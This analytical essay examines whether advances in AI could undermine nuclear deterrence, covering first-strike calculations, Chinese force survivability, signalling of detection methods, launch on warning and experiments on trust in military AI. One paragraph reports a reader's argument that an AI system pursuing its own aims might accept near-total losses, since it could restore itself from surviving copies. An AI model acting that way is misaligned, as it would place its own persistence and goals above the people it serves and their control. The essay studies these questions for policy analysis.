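In *Foreign Affairs* and an interview with 80,000 Hours in November 2025, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argued that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. An attacker has to overcome submarines, launchers, silos and command systems together, while the defender only has to preserve enough weapons to retaliate with unacceptable damage. The defender doesn't need technology as good as the attacker's, because netting, decoys and driving launchers faster are all cheap ways to add to the attacker's uncertainty.

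They also doubt that a president would act on a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a state would have to gain before a first strike became worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Here *π* is the probability that the strike prevents retaliation, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the loss from attempting it. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, in arbitrary units, a 35 per cent chance of success requires a gain of about 189, nearly twice the damage from retaliation. A 90 per cent chance requires a gain of about 12, and a 99 per cent chance requires about 2.

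The formula leaves out the risk of waiting, so a leader who feared being attacked first might accept worse odds. It still shows why confidence needs to be justified, because a leader who believed the chance of success was 99 per cent when it was really 35 would attack for a gain far too small to be worth the real risk.

That confidence would be hard to gain. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails against fewer than one target in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A navy can practise following foreign submarines in peacetime, as the United States did for years during the Cold War, but it cannot practise sinking them or find out how they would behave in a real attack. The attacker also could not rehearse the attacks on launchers, silos and command systems together.

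Their historical evidence is weaker. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. But the American arsenal was small for most of that time, so this restraint is weak evidence of how a government would act if it believed it could disarm its rival completely. He also acknowledges that the Soviet Union was slow to respond when the United States became good at tracking its submarines. States can therefore leave a weakness in their nuclear forces open for years.

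### What a large lead in AI might change

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has been out of reach mainly because it costs too much. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could automate much of the engineering, management and paperwork behind military hardware. If this cut costs tenfold for only one country, that country could afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors to threaten its rival's forces. He also expects more accurate missiles with smaller warheads to reduce a strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which would make leaders less reluctant to order one.

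His cost figures don't quite support a tenfold fall in costs. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration for another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI made both free, 31 to 51 per cent would remain, so costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

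AI could lower some of the cost of interceptors. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to determine which way they are facing. A star tracker can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over very few units. But a country that built 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs over many units with or without AI, and materials and factory work would then make up most of the price.

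Pimpale's other main argument is about the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would spend less.

This comparison leaves out the orbiting interceptors that are too far away to reach a missile. If the attacker needs 1,600 in orbit for each missile it has to stop, then even at $100,000 each they would cost $160 million per missile. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the defender's missiles, the defender would have to build 20 for one to survive. Those 20 would cost $20 million at $1 million each, but $200 million at a more realistic $10 million each, which would give the attacker the advantage. The result depends on prices that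 nobody knows yet.

Other writers consider much more capable AI than Pimpale does. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence* means AI that far surpasses them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) says Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to find a rival's weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

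Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether better detection would make a disarming strike possible, because nuclear weapons use old and fairly simple technology, they are not networked, and superintelligence would not change how the sea distorts sound. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, similarly thinks an attempt to disable every weapon would be unlikely to succeed completely and could leave dozens of warheads usable. Both objections are reasonable, but they apply to methods people have already imagined. No one can rule out a method that only a superintelligence would discover, but that possibility is not evidence that such a method exists.

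Separately, the threat of retaliation might deter an attacker less. In the discussion of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader argued that an AI system pursuing its own aims could accept losing nearly everything on its side, because it could restore itself from surviving copies. The essay's author replied that governments that care about their citizens are much easier to deter. The reader's argument would matter only if such a system controlled the decision to attack, or if leaders came to value their own populations less.

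### The size of the lead and the time to build

Pimpale and Winter-Levy agree that speed would decide whether better detection makes a disarming strike possible. For Winter-Levy, the critical question is how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage compared with how fast other states adapt. The decisive variable in Pimpale's longer essay is how quickly the attacker can deploy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to superintelligence, also lists a very rapid leap in military capability as one condition for a decisive advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress.

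Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, and that turning a sufficient lead into a disarming capability would take two to five years. If the lead stayed at seven months, then for at least the last 17 months of that period China would have AI as good as the United States had at the start. The present lead would therefore not be enough. Pimpale thinks it could grow if AI speeds up its own development and countries protect their research better, which is possible.

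Russia is in a weaker position than China because it has no comparable AI industry. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, that Russia's would only delay the United States, and that smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or dominate. This ranking makes sense if the American lead in AI lasts many years. In the short term, Russia's much larger deployed arsenal protects it better than China's does.

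AI may design a satellite in a day, but building, launching and testing it still takes time. Pimpale accepts that much manufacturing knowledge exists only in workers' experience. The same delays affect defenders. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. A navy that discovered a serious weakness in its submarines could not replace them within Pimpale's two to five years.

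A defender can put up netting, build decoys and send more launchers out of garrison much faster than an attacker can put large numbers of interceptors in orbit. But Pimpale argues that the side with better AI would also overcome each new countermeasure faster. This argument is most convincing when the attacker only needs to update software, which it can do in hours, and least convincing when it has to build more hardware.

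A defender could see large satellite constellations, and Pimpale acknowledges that missile defences on this scale would be hard to develop in secret. Winter-Levy thinks better analysis of data that a state already collects is more worrying, because a rival might never learn about it. Better analysis could also remove the long construction period. But software cannot recover a signal that no sensor has recorded, so a secret breakthrough is more plausible against launchers, which satellites photograph all the time, than against submarines in the open ocean.

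On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani make a stronger case than Pimpale when arsenals are large and one country leads in AI by a few months. Pimpale's argument becomes much stronger if one country stays years ahead and learns to manufacture hardware far more cheaply. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing for a rival's lead with a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which a country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter fast-changing AI-enabled forces.

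### Disarming a rival and coercing it

*Coercing* a rival means getting concessions from it by threatening harm, which is different from disarming it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a similar distinction between "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence remained intact, and a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance.

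A state able to disarm a rival would have enormous leverage even if it never used that capability. Pimpale argues that the state could reveal the capability and get its way without a war. But the rival would then learn what it had to counter, so the leverage might not last.

A stronger state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival without being able to disarm it, but the rival's weapons limit what it can demand. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet still struggle to make it do anything it strongly opposes. On issues that matter enough to the weaker side, willingness to risk nuclear war counts for more than wealth.

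Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with a large AI lead could win more conventional proxy wars, because its rivals would not risk nuclear war over lesser issues. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower method, in which the leading state makes a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, until its rival has lost most of its power. This is dangerous because nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke the rival's leader to react violently, and it may be a minor one.

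Even a state that could reliably defeat its rival might decide not to attack. Delaney distinguishes a *decisive* advantage, which makes a state almost certain to achieve its aims, from an *overwhelming* one, which lets it achieve them with almost no harm to itself. If a few Chinese warheads survived, the United States might be certain to win a war but still expect to lose several cities.

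## How doubt about survival affects attacker and defender

No government can test a disarming strike in advance, so each side acts on an estimate of how many weapons would survive. The estimates may differ, and each government also has to guess what the other believes. Doubt about how many weapons would survive can deter the attacker but also frighten the defender.

### Survival and beliefs about survival

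In this invented example, a country has 100 launchers and a stronger rival that might attack it.

| | Launchers that would survive |
|---|---|
| Actual survivability | 10 |
| The defender's belief | 2 |
| The rival's belief | 20 |
| What the defender thinks the rival believes | 0 |
| What the rival thinks the defender believes | 50 |

The rival expects 20 of the defender's launchers to fire back, so it doesn't want to attack. The defender doesn't know this and fears an attack at any moment. If the defender sends its launchers out of garrison to protect them, the rival may think it is preparing to strike, because the rival assumes the defender expects 50 launchers to survive and so has little reason to be afraid.

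Deterrence depends directly on what the rival believes, while the defender's alarm depends more on what the defender thinks the rival believes. The defender has little evidence of those beliefs beyond spies' reports, official statements and the weapons the rival buys.

Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe the United States' reluctance to say whether it accepts *mutual vulnerability* with China, a condition in which each country could devastate the other even after being attacked. They quote Chinese experts who found it worrying that the United States could not answer "so simple a question". A clear yes would help, but China would still have to decide whether to believe it.

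Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, explain why they judge American programmes by what the equipment can do rather than by its declared purpose. One of their examples is the missile defence radar that the United States and South Korea agreed in 2016 to deploy in South Korea. The radar would see the front of a North Korean warhead flying south, but the back of a Chinese warhead flying towards America. Some decoys resemble real warheads only from the front, so the radar might help American interceptors ignore Chinese decoys, even if it was intended only for defence against North Korea.

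Outsiders find it just as hard to tell what China believes. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) found that many Chinese authors writing between 2017 and 2022 thought their country could no longer be confident of deterring others. Yet a former senior colonel quoted in Liu's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back at a first strike* (2020) said two decades of work had ensured that China could retaliate. Military authors who want a bigger budget have a reason to sound worried, though, and a retired officer speaking to a newspaper has a reason to sound confident.

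### One estimate, two thresholds

Suppose both governments put the chance that a new detection system works at between 10 and 60 per cent. The attacker will strike only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that the system works, so it does not strike. The defender changes how it operates its forces, because its threshold for doing so is a risk that might be above 20 per cent.

Both thresholds are reasonable. An attacker that is wrong could lose several cities, while a defender that is wrong has at first only spent money and effort on a danger that wasn't there. (Some of the precautions carry dangers of their own.)

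More accurate information may not change either government's decision. If both narrowed their estimates to between 30 and 40 per cent, the attacker would still wait and the defender would still act. A detection system can therefore alarm the country it monitors even when it is much too unreliable to use in a first strike.

Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, noticed a similar gap during the Cold War. He said that American retaliation needed only 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians, but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. He was talking about retaliation on behalf of allies, but the same gap applies to a country protecting itself. In the earlier table of hidden targets, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 targets had a 36 per cent chance of destroying them all. The attacker would therefore face a 64 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation,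 while the defender would face a 36 per cent chance of having nothing left to retaliate with.

### How fear of attack feeds on itself

Schelling's paper on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack starts with a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns, and both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the householder may fear that the burglar will shoot, the burglar may fear that the householder will shoot out of fear, and so on. These fears give both of them a reason to shoot first that they didn't have at the start.

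A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when this happens between governments. Peace costs a government nothing, and being attacked first costs it 100. Attacking first costs it *c*, because some retaliation would probably still come. If the government thinks the other side will attack with probability *p*, it does better to attack first when

100*p* > *c*.

With secure forces on both sides, *c* might be 80, and a government would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that an attack was coming. If better detection reduced *c* to 20, the government would have to be only more than 20 per cent sure.

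Neither government knows the other's *c* exactly. Suppose each thinks the other's could be anything from 2 to 62, all equally likely, and sees a 5 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons unrelated to fear. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. They might attack anyway, so the risk is 5 per cent.
2. They see the same 5 per cent risk from us. If their *c* is below 5, that is enough to make them attack, which raises the risk to about 10 per cent.
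3. They have worked this out too and now see a 10 per cent risk from us. That would be enough for more possible values of *c*, so the risk is about 17 per cent.

Each further step uses the same formula,

new *p* = 0.05 + 0.95 × (100*p* − 2) / 60,

and the estimate rises to 29, 48, 78 and finally 100 per cent. Two governments that both preferred peace have each concluded that the other will attack.

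Now suppose that both forces are harder to destroy, and that *c* is certainly at least 30. A 5 per cent risk is no longer enough to make either side attack, so the estimate never rises above 5 per cent. Survivable forces can prevent the spiral without removing all fear, as long as neither side would act on the small amount that is always there.

Leaders don't follow this reasoning through six rounds, and they can also look for evidence of a rival's intentions. If satellites show that the rival's bombers are parked and most of its submarines are in port, an attack is less likely. Lonergan thinks AI could strengthen deterrence by helping states judge each other's intentions, provided the software is reliable. The same surveillance could therefore make a first strike both more attractive and seemingly less necessary.

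### Wu's case for uncertain retaliation

The usual goal of a nuclear power is *assured retaliation*: some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, lists four ways to achieve this: a very large arsenal, quiet submarines that are always on patrol, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or mobile missiles that keep moving at random. Wu argues that China had none of these but still deterred its rivals.

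His explanation is *first-strike uncertainty*, the probability that a country that attacks first will suffer nuclear retaliation. The term comes from Devin Hagerty's work on India and Pakistan. Concealment raises this probability because it protects some weapons from attack and because it makes the attacker doubt its information, even when the hiding places are not very good. An American planner who remembered the 1,460 strikes against Iraqi Scud missiles would have good reason for such doubt, since there was no evidence that any strike had destroyed a launcher.

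Wu thinks Lieber and Press unreasonably assumed perfect American intelligence when they argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China. But he also thinks Avery Goldstein was too optimistic in arguing that China's small force deterred by creating uncertainty, because there may be too little uncertainty to deter. Wu therefore asks "how uncertain is enough?"

China tested its first bomb in 1964, but in 1969 the Soviet Union still threatened it with nuclear attack. The summary of Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* says that the two superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate in the mid-1970s, after it deployed the DF-3 missile. China's leaders became confident in that ability only in the mid-1980s, when their missile units could launch without outside help. Foreign governments could see the missiles but not the units' problems, and probably assumed that China could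 retaliate.

Wu considers this gap stabilising because each side overestimates the other's ability to retaliate and knows the limits of its own, which makes both cautious. This argument is convincing for the stronger country but less so for the weaker one, because a government that knows how vulnerable its forces are may become either cautious or alarmed.

Washington and Moscow exchanged the coordinates of their silos as part of arms control, whereas China tried to protect its silos by keeping their locations secret. The large silo fields that researchers found in satellite images in 2021 are hard to reconcile with that approach.

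### What the survivability model found

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test how vulnerable China was to an attack by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's retaliation "has been and remains far from assured", and concluded that China needs very little certainty to consider its deterrent effective. Wu (2019) adds that China put political control of its weapons ahead of survivability. He also thinks the United States is very unlikely to reduce China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

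The model assumes that in a crisis, China would move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites closer to where they would launch, giving American sensors several chances to detect them. CSIS later applied the model to China's forces in 2025 and to a larger force it might have in 2035. The results below are from CSIS, not Wu.

| Part of the force | What survives an American first strike |
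|---|---|
| Silo missiles, 2025 | none expected |
| Silo missiles, 2035, with all the new silos loaded | 2 to 3 |
| Mobile launchers in peacetime | very few |
| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | at most 22, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The last row depends heavily on how likely the launchers are to be detected. CSIS derived those probabilities from Wu's 2020 study, so the row can't show how much AI has changed them. Nobody can measure what share of the launchers the United States would find and destroy, and a ten-point difference in the estimate can halve the number that survive. For example, if China had 100 launchers on high alert, 20 would survive if the United States destroyed 80 per cent of them, but only 10 would survive if it destroyed 90 per cent.

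Even the low figure of 30 warheads could deter. Li and Wu's upper figure for the American system is 64 interceptors. At four per warhead, those could engage only 16 of the 30, and the other 14 would get through, each with a yield of 425 kilotons. China's safety also depends partly on Russia's weapons. CSIS notes that a strike on China would use up too many American warheads if the United States had to keep half its deployed arsenal to deter Russia.

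The model is better evidence that China's force was vulnerable than that its leaders were content with it. Wu infers a low standard from China's having lived with a vulnerable force for decades. But China may have wanted a safer one and lacked the money or technology, or its leaders may not have known how vulnerable it was. Its rapid build-up since then suggests that it now wants more certainty, although prestige and other motives could explain some of the new missiles.

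### Overconfident attackers and frightened defenders

Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would succeed restrains an attacker only if the attacker recognizes it. The allied forces that hunted Iraqi Scuds in 1991 may not have destroyed any of the launchers they claimed. If leaders planning a disarming strike were that overconfident, uncertainty would not protect the defender.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a pattern that makes such errors more likely with a new technology. People tend to overestimate the technology at first, during what the article calls a hype period, and may later underestimate it even though it has improved.

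Hype about detection can mislead both attacker and defender. Suppose a detection system works 30 per cent of the time, but its developers persuade everyone that the figure is 96 per cent. The attacker's 95 per cent threshold no longer holds it back, and the defender is more frightened than it needs to be. If both governments later put the system's chance of success at 10 per cent when it is really 70, the relationship will look stable, but the defender will see no reason to fix a serious weakness.

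An attacker's leaders would still have to believe that tracking, timing, command and missile defence would all work, as well as detection. Doubters in their own government could challenge any of these assumptions. That provides some protection against hype, but less if the same software or officials produce all the estimates.

Wu's argument could also fail because a government that fears losing its weapons may fire them first, a danger that strategists call *use it or lose it*. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2022) examines this and two other ways that a conventional war between China and the United States could become nuclear by mistake. He rates the overall risk as extremely low, as long as both sides take precautions and show restraint.

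The earlier model gives a reason to take this seriously. China could not disarm the United States by striking first and would still suffer a devastating response. Its *c* would therefore be close to 100, and it would gain almost nothing by firing first unless it was nearly certain that an attack was coming. Schelling's spiral is strongest between two countries that can disarm each other. If only one can, the weaker country has good reason to fear an attack but would gain little by striking first.

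A government losing its launchers in a conventional war might fire one or two nuclear weapons as a warning, hoping to stop the war. It might also think that using its weapons badly is better than losing them for nothing. Fear can also do harm without causing a first strike. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that threats to China's ability to retaliate could create strong pressure to build more weapons or adopt launch on warning.

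On balance, Wu's account explains how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved towards China better than it predicts how an alarmed China would behave. Leaders who never expected assured retaliation lose less when it becomes more uncertain. The writings CNA surveyed suggest that this tolerance of uncertainty may be declining.

### Revealing or hiding a detection method

A state that learns to find a rival's weapons has to decide whether to reveal the method. If it does, the rival may become more careful about provoking it, but will also look for countermeasures. Keeping the method secret preserves an advantage for wartime, but the method can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

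Suppose a new method finds 80 per cent of a rival's launchers, and the rival could cut this to 20 per cent within six months of learning about the method. Revealing it would give the attacker six months of influence. Hiding it might keep the figure at 80 per cent for years, although the rival could lower it by accident, for example by buying different camouflage netting.

Green and Long have studied how states choose between revealing and concealing clandestine military capabilities. In their account, the choice depends largely on how well the rival could counter the capability once it knew about it, and on whether the state has other ways to do the same job. A state with several independent methods can reveal one and still rely on the rest, but it should conceal a fragile method if it has no other.

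American submarine tracking during the Cold War shows both sides of this choice. Green and Long argue that the United States became much better at following Soviet missile submarines than most outsiders realised. The US Navy guarded its methods closely because the Soviet Union could counter them by building quieter boats. Some of this information leaked anyway through John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985. The material he sold helped the Soviet navy learn how exposed its submarines were, and its later boats were much quieter.

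In 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that included attacking Soviet missile submarines early in a war, but it did not explain how it would find them. A state that reveals a capability but hides how it works can gain some influence over its rival while giving the rival less help in countering it. By then, disclosure probably helped the Soviet navy little in any case, since it already knew its submarines were too noisy.

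The case is limited evidence because the United States had decades of practice at sea, which made its claim credible without details. A state with a new and untested method would find it harder to convince others.

Secrecy also prevents a defender from taking comfort in silence. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival has a secret way to find launchers, and that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a spy or a leak would expose such a method. After a quiet year, the probability falls only to

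(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28 per cent.

A defender that acts on any risk above 20 per cent would have to wait six years before it could relax.

### Software that nobody can count

AI makes this doubt last longer, because a defender can see a new radar satellite but not an update to the software that analyses its images. Such an update may let an attacker use the same satellite to find launchers that it used to miss.

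Suppose there is also a 3 per cent chance each year that a rival without a secret method will develop one. In the last example, a quiet year lowered the defender's estimate from 30 to about 28 per cent. The new possibility raises it back to 30, and this repeats every year. The defender can therefore never relax, even if its rival never develops a method.

Li and Wu argue that changing the number of warheads on either side by half would make little difference to how many Chinese weapons survive a first strike. The quality of American intelligence matters more, but no treaty has ever measured it.

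Software is also hard to use as a threat. Lonergan points out that AI capabilities are especially difficult to signal by displaying them, because AI is opaque and there are incentives to keep it secret. A government could show its rival a list of where the rival's launchers were last week, but the list might have come from a spy, and it would help the rival work out which hiding places had failed. A government could also claim to have the software, but it could do so even if it didn't, so the rival may not believe the claim enough to make concessions. The rival may still believe it enough to be alarmed, because alarm requires much less confidence.

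In one respect, AI could make states more willing to reveal what they can do. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, retraining a radar detector undid nearly all the effect of metal reflectors. A state that expects to overcome countermeasures quickly by retraining loses less by revealing its method. Retraining would not help against a countermeasure that removed the signal altogether, such as parking vehicles in tunnels.

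A defender can limit its uncertainty by assuming that its rival's software is perfect and working out what the known sensors still couldn't do. In the earlier tracking example, a launcher had 30 minutes to drive away even if analysis was instant. The defender can rely on that delay without knowing how good the rival's software is, but only if it knows about all the sensors. A planner who assumes the worst about software will probably wonder about hidden sensors too.

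## What nuclear states and their crews do when they doubt survival

A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack can't wait until it is certain. It can build more of them, hide them better or prepare to fire them sooner. Some of these choices also make an unintended nuclear war more likely.

### Seven responses and their risks

| Response | What it protects | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
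| More weapons | The number left after an attack | The rival may fear a first strike and build more too |
| Dispersal | Launchers and bombers that an attacker could destroy at their bases | Looks like preparation for war, and puts more weapons on the road |
| Decoys | Real launchers, by drawing warheads away from them | False convoys may look like mobilisation |
| Better warning | Time for leaders to decide | Leaders may trust the system too much |
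| Launch on warning | Missiles in silos | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delegated launch authority | Retaliation after an attack kills or isolates the leaders | An officer may launch by mistake or without good reason |
| More automation | Speed, and retaliation without people | An error may take effect before anyone notices it |

More weapons, dispersal and decoys allow a government to wait before it decides. Launch on warning gives up that time, but it can seem worthwhile. Suppose a country has 100 silo missiles and only two would survive an attack. If it has a 70 per cent chance of launching all 100 in time, it would fire about 71 on average, compared with two if it waited.

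The danger is that leaders respond to an attack that isn't happening. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches them once every ten years on average, and they have a 2 per cent chance of acting on it. Over 30 years, the risk of a mistaken launch is about 6 per cent. If better software halved the number of false alarms, but leaders trusted it more and became 5 per cent likely to act on each one, the risk would rise to about 7 per cent.

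Better warning can still reduce danger if leaders use the extra minutes to check the evidence. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who worry about AI in this role also see possible stabilising effects. One of its examples is more consistent tracking of an adversary's systems. Such tracking may reassure the country doing it, but it alarms a country that relies on hiding its launchers.

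The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system because it feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. In most accounts, the system would contact the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Such a system can reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because retaliation no longer depends on the leaders surviving. A mistaken transfer of authority would require both a false detection and a loss of contact, but a single accident might cause both.

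A fully automatic system would not need the commanders either, and leaders could not back down if the computer was wrong. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the attraction is that handing the launch decision to a computer makes leaders' threat more credible because they can no longer back down.

### China's silos, submarines and launchers

China has responded to doubts about survival mainly by building more missiles. CSIS counts 350 new silo launchers by the 2030s but considers silos a poor way to survive a disarming strike. The silos would still increase the number of warheads an attacker needs, since destroying all 350 would take 700 at two warheads per silo.

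The silos would be much more useful if China could launch their missiles before incoming warheads arrived. According to CSIS, this would require well-practised launch procedures and a stronger warning system than the three satellites China has now. The silos could be a step towards launch on warning, or a way to make the United States use up warheads attacking them. Some experts instead think China is pursuing great-power status or even nuclear superiority.

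China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first. CSIS describes a Chinese view that this policy is compatible with strategic stability as long as China can withstand a comprehensive nuclear attack and then retaliate. Launch on warning arguably fits the policy when the warning is right, but launching on a false warning would mean China had used nuclear weapons first by mistake.

China would also have to give up some political control to launch quickly. Storing warheads apart from missiles, as China is thought to do, makes an unauthorised launch very difficult, but a missile without a warhead is no use for launch on warning.

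China always has one of its six missile submarines on patrol, but CSIS expects that in a crisis American and allied forces would confine the submarines to protected waters. From there, even China's new JL-3 missile could not reach most of the United States. A submarine that left those waters could threaten more targets but would be easier to find.

Keeping more mobile launchers away from their garrisons in peacetime would probably help China most, since CSIS expects few launchers in garrison to survive a surprise attack. But if the dispersed launchers carried warheads, the risk of accidents would grow. If crews collected the warheads only in a crisis, American satellites might detect the movement and analysts might mistake it for preparation to attack.

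The attacks of 2025 showed that drones, as well as long-range missiles, can threaten nuclear forces. Ukraine spent 18 months planning its drone attack on Russian bombers. CSIS puts the number of aircraft hit at 40 and cites estimates that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of Russia's operational strategic bombers, but Kristensen and Korda mention only several damaged strategic bombers.

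CSIS concludes from this attack and Israel's campaign against Iranian launchers that mobile forces must now survive a combination of spies, hidden drones and conventional weapons. It adds that the United States has shown it can attack deeply buried sites without nuclear weapons. This matters for China because Wu's model assumes launchers would move to underground sites in a crisis.

Launch on warning would not protect a base from drones that agents had hidden nearby, because missile-warning satellites would not detect the drones. Guards, hangars and searches of nearby lorries would help, with little risk of escalation. These lessons come from analysts in Washington, and Chinese planners may have drawn different ones.

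### Do confident states take fewer risks with AI?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that states are more careful with AI when they are confident they can retaliate. They gain little from saving a few minutes in a launch decision, so they have less reason to accept unreliable software. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders may think those minutes are worth the risk.

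He divides the pattern of early hype and later doubt about a new technology into three stages:

- **Overtrust.** People stop looking for the technology's errors. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot air defence system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to attacks on friendly aircraft.
- **Undertrust.** The technology improves, but earlier disappointments make people reluctant to use it. Horowitz's historical example is the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.
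- **Calibration.** With experience, people's trust comes to match how well the technology works.

Horowitz considers overtrust the most dangerous stage for strategic stability. Undertrust is also risky, because officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. But he thinks a little undertrust could be useful when software reports a missile attack. The stages are a rough model, since some technologies are never hyped and an accident can reverse adoption. He says there is too little evidence to judge how AI affects strategic stability, because its integration into nuclear systems is still at an early stage.

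The United States partly fits his hypothesis. Its 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The general in charge of its nuclear bombers also wanted people aboard the new B-21. Russia has announced Poseidon, its uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. But Russia's large arsenal makes it a poor example of a state with an insecure second strike. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed systems partly to a different cause, its weaker conventional forces.

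The United States is adopting AI even though it is confident that its nuclear forces would survive. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that the head of US Strategic Command called AI "central" to modernising the nuclear command system. He wanted it to process data, share information with allies and support decisions, with humans making the final judgement.

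This does not refute the hypothesis, which is about dangerous uses of AI, but it shows that the hypothesis depends heavily on which uses count as dangerous. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2025) worried more about software that supports rapid decisions than about software whose output people have time to check. Software that advises a president with ten minutes to respond belongs in the more worrying category, even if the president makes the final choice.

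A confident state may also take on such risks unintentionally. Saltini and colleagues note that many American command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Software that a military buys to fight faster in a conventional war could therefore influence nuclear decisions.

China is a harder test of the hypothesis that insecure nuclear states are more willing to automate. Its ability to retaliate is much less certain than America's, yet it has traditionally put political control ahead of survivability, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control nuclear weapons. China therefore appears to be insecure but wary of automation. However, if Chinese leaders were content with uncertain retaliation, as Wu argues, they may have felt secure enough to be cautious, which would fit the hypothesis.

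The hypothesis is hard to test because outsiders usually infer a government's confidence from its behaviour, which is what the hypothesis is meant to predict. Horowitz adds another complication by suggesting that autocrats might prefer software to officers they distrust. He also suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might find automation attractive because they see themselves as vulnerable, but this is conjecture.

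### What human doubt can do

During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction instead of an attack. This is the best-known example of what a doubtful officer can do, although the false alarm was not an AI failure. Horowitz fears that a government that trusts its warning software more might employ fewer officers like Petrov, or that its officers might stop questioning the software.

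If an officer dismisses a real attack as a false alarm, the country could lose its silo missiles. It could still retaliate if 100 other missiles would survive, but if only two would, it might be left almost defenceless, and everyone in the warning system would be under more pressure to believe an alarm. Survivable forces therefore also protect against false alarms, because officers and leaders can doubt an alarm knowing that the country could still retaliate if it were real.

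People are sometimes wrong to doubt a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. People need to be able to tell when to trust a system, and researchers have tried to measure this ability in several experiments.

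### Experiments on trust in military AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested.

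In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

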